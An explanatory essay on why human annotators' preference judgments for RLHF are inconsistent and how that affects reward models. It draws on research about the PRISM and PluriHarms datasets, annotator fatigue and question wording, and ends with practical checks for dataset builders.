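Annotators may also disagree about what the AI can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road, while someone who doubts this will prefer the inland road, though both want to arrive quickly and safely. In an experiment, they changed people's preferences by changing those people's beliefs about the system's abilities.

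These cases need different remedies, but a filter based on agreement treats them all alike. More judgments will average out random slips. If people's values differ, the developer has to represent both views or choose between them openly. Clearer instructions will help if people read "helpful" differently, and accurate information about the car will help if they misjudge its driving.

### Four kinds of answer

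Ghafouri and colleagues argue that before combining people's answers, a developer should ask whether the answers are preferences at all. They distinguish four kinds of answer: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artifacts, and genuine preferences. Measurement artifacts come from problems with the task, such as a misread answer or a misunderstood scale. Genuine preferences can vary in how settled they are.

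A search of PRISM, a large collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, found 44 cases in which the same person rated the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Kind of answer | Example, with one annotator's scores | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
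| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A reply that only repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training and allow for different views |

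Distinguishing weak preferences from random ratings is useful because they need different remedies. Someone who picks A over B in 75% of settings may have a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn, but random ratings of a greeting contain no preference to learn.

The counts are less informative. All 44 cases were chosen because they were inconsistent, so they can't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators' answers in general. The researchers labeled all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, but they based that label partly on whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content. The greeting's inconsistent scores may also simply reflect what it was compared with. PRISM's participants often scored several models' replies side by side, so the same greeting could look poor next to a livelier reply and excellent next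 to a broken one.

### How often do annotators contradict themselves?

Ghafouri and colleagues drew those 44 cases from a wider count of inconsistencies, which used the same 15-point threshold but also included pairs that were only similar. Of the pairs in this wider count, they found inconsistencies in 19.9% in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% in PluriHarms (240 of 673), though both figures need careful interpretation.

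In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt and the same reply. In most of the others, the person scored two different replies and may have had good reason to prefer one. An appendix reports a rate of 54.9% at the same similarity threshold, from a pool of almost 44,000 pairs, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers count.

The PluriHarms figure comes from just seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged one request worse than the other in four of these pairs, for instance because it asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. About 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings came from people who rated the worse request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should. By a stricter standard, which counts only large differences between equivalent requests and clear reversals between unequal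 ones, 11.6% of the 673 ratings were inconsistent.

The three remaining pairs are the best evidence because the requests differed only in wording, though a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. In these pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. Both ask how to defeat a reactor's safety systems, so the 0 is hard to justify, even if one request might sound more like sabotage.

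Adding annotators would help with only some of these pairs. The two reactor requests averaged 79.6 and 64.7, so the wording shifted ratings in a common direction, and more annotators would only measure that bias more precisely. Two versions of a question about finding security flaws in an app averaged 48.2 and 49.3, even though 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Those differences went both ways, so more annotators would cancel them out.

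### Why filtering favours a stricter view of harm

Removing the least consistent annotators can change which views a dataset represents. When Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half, the more consistent half rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average. Keeping only that half would therefore select for a stricter view of harm as well as steadier answers. Goldin and Reck's covariance term describes this correlation between consistency and opinion.

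The developer couldn't fix this by rebalancing the remaining annotators by age, sex, education or politics, because these traits barely predicted who was inconsistent.

The researchers' measure of consistency may explain part of the gap. They sorted requests into themes, such as child harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by how much the same person's ratings varied across random groups of requests. They counted a low ratio as consistent.

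Two hypothetical annotators, Ana and Ben, both rate five requests about office software at 10. Ana rates all five requests about child safety at 90, so her ratio for that theme is 0. Ben rates the child-safety requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, depending on how dangerous he finds each one. His ratio is about 1.1, slightly worse than a random grouping, though he might give the same ratings again next week. Removing Ben would raise the average child-safety rating from 70 to 90 and discard the ratings that distinguish a worried parent's question from a predator's.

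The size of the effect is also uncertain. Filtering reportedly flips the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. To test this, the researchers simulated repeated panels of five and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the verdict flipped for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they used only the more consistent half, and for 11 (7.3%) when they used only the less consistent half. The 18.6% looks like the sum of these two figures, so the better estimate for filtering is probably 11%. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the halves, and dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by about half as much.

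Many of these requests were borderline, so a small change in the share of people who call a request harmful could reverse the majority verdict. For example, the verdict changes if filtering raises that share from 48% to 52%.

None of this shows whether the stricter verdicts are better. The annotators who give them may notice dangers that others miss, or may react to the topic without reading the details, as Ana seems to. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves a reward model, and they call this an open question. A company can decide to make its model more cautious and tell people so, but a company that removes inconsistent annotators may make its model more cautious without realising it.

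### Tired and distressed annotators

An annotator's judgment may also change during the work. Lambert lists the effect of repetitive labelling on people's preferences among the field's open questions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose a way to investigate it, focusing on lasting changes in an annotator's mood, attention and self-control caused by the conditions of the job.

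They argue that such changes need not average out. Suppose a user in distress writes to a chatbot, and annotators compare a measured, practical answer with one that offers instant reassurance. When rested, one annotator values the practical answer 1 point more and picks it 73% of the time. After weeks of reading disturbing material, she values the reassuring answer 1 point more and picks the practical one 27% of the time.

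If 30% of the judgments come from people in the strained state, the practical answer wins 59% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.37 points instead of 1. If 60% do, the reassuring answer wins most comparisons. Collecting more judgments under the same conditions would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result. An agreement filter could make the result worse, because once most of the team is exhausted, it would tend to remove the rested annotators' judgments as outliers.

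Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot answers. Some workers may do both jobs and carry the strain from one to the other. Datasets seldom record how long someone had been working, when they last took a break or what they had just read.

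Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore suggest an audit that outsiders could start by examining public models' output, including how early and how strongly a model validates the user's feelings. That seems a weak test of what happened to annotators, because a model could learn the same habit from rested people who like reassurance. A company can test this more directly by recording working hours and showing the same comparisons to the same people at the start and end of a shift. If their choices change in the same direction, the company can adjust the shifts and give less weight to judgments made late in a shift.

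### Changing the question instead of the data

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that collecting human feedback is partly survey research and partly content moderation. Companies select people, question them and combine their answers, as in a survey, but the result also determines what a model may say. Companies tell annotators in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements, so the data partly reflect the company's own position.

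D'Alonzo and colleagues find current practice weak by the standards of survey research. For example, developers often don't define whose opinions they want to represent or establish that their questions measure what they are supposed to. After reading OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onwards, the researchers also conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge how well a model reflects different people's values.

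If annotation is a survey, a developer can improve the questions as well as clean up the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple driving game. A vehicle crosses a grid, losing points for each move, collecting coins and earning 50 points at its destination. The researchers taught participants these values, so the researchers knew which rewards a learner should infer from the participants' choices.

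People compared short clips of a vehicle taking two different paths. In one clip, the vehicle might collect a coin while driving away from the destination, and in the other it might head straight there. The standard method assumes that people prefer the clip with more points in it, but many judge how well the vehicle is driving. A learner that mistakes one kind of judgment for the other can infer the wrong rewards.

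Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed only the question. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about outcomes moved answers slightly but significantly towards the path with more points in the clip, while asking about decision-making had no significant effect. But with either of these questions, the learner found rewards that led to near-perfect driving more often than it did with the first.

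Explaining the intended way of judging and letting people practise it had a larger effect on their answers. When people moved on to a different game, only the simpler way of judging carried over. The researchers suspect that the harder one had tired them out. In another version of the game, with an element of chance, a question designed to encourage one way of judging significantly encouraged a different one. Designers therefore need to test whether a new wording has the effect they intend.

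The experiments were small, with nine or ten people in each group that saw a new question or received training. In the experiment on wording, the researchers kept 27 participants and excluded 33, mainly for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. They also left out every answer of "can't tell". Because the researchers had told people what to value, the results can't show which question best brings out the values people already have.

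The approach still has an advantage over filtering because it can collect information that the original question missed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery. People asked about outcomes will say that winning is better than losing, but if asked about decisions, they may say that buying the ticket was a mistake. An AI financial adviser needs both judgments, which could be mixed up in a dataset that recorded only answers to "Which do you prefer?"

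### Checks a dataset builder can afford

Most developers can't interview every annotator, but they can build a few tests into the ordinary annotation work. They should also try out the instructions before that work begins. Eckman (2025), who works on survey methods, recommends writing instructions at an eighth-grade reading level (about age 13).

The simplest test is to show people some comparisons twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't just remember their answers. For a project with 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000.

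They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but that isn't enough to judge individuals. An annotator who repeats 80% of her choices on average will usually match herself on 12 to 19 items out of 20, while someone guessing between two answers will usually match on 6 to 14. With 100 repeats, the two are easy to tell apart. Small numbers of repeats per person are more useful for finding the kinds of question on which many people waver.

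Annotators who give the same answer each time may still be responding to an item's wording. To test for this, a developer can write two versions of 10% to 15% of the items and randomly give each annotator one version of each, which requires no extra judgments. If the average judgment differs between versions, the problem lies with the question, and removing annotators won't solve it.

The two versions must ask for the same thing. "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" don't, because a correct answer can leave something out. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that writing 1,000 pairs takes two to four hours of skilled work, but that is less than 15 seconds per pair, so a careful developer should allow much more time.

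An annotator who always picks the answer on the left will look perfectly consistent when she sees the same comparison again in the same order. Swapping the answers in half of the repeats reveals this habit without requiring extra annotations. The developer should also randomise the order of the answers in the main dataset so that a general preference for the left doesn't favour either answer, although it will still make annotators' preferences look weaker than they are.

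Without a "no preference" option, annotators have to choose an answer even when they have no view. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend letting people say that they are unsure or can't judge, and not penalising them for it. Separate options for "these are equally good" and "I can't tell" would be better still, because only the first is a judgment about the answers.

A developer who adds these options has to decide how to count them. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, and 36 prefer A, 24 prefer B and 40 think they are equally good. If the developer drops the ties, A has 60% of the remaining votes, and a reward model with β at 1 learns a gap of 0.41 points. Counting each tie as half a vote for each answer gives A 56% and a gap of 0.24. The second method is better when people see no difference, because it keeps their judgment that the answers are close. If the 40 had instead said that they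 couldn't tell, splitting their votes would record an opinion they didn't give. In that case, the developer should leave their responses out of the calculation, record how many there were, and find out what those people would have needed to know.
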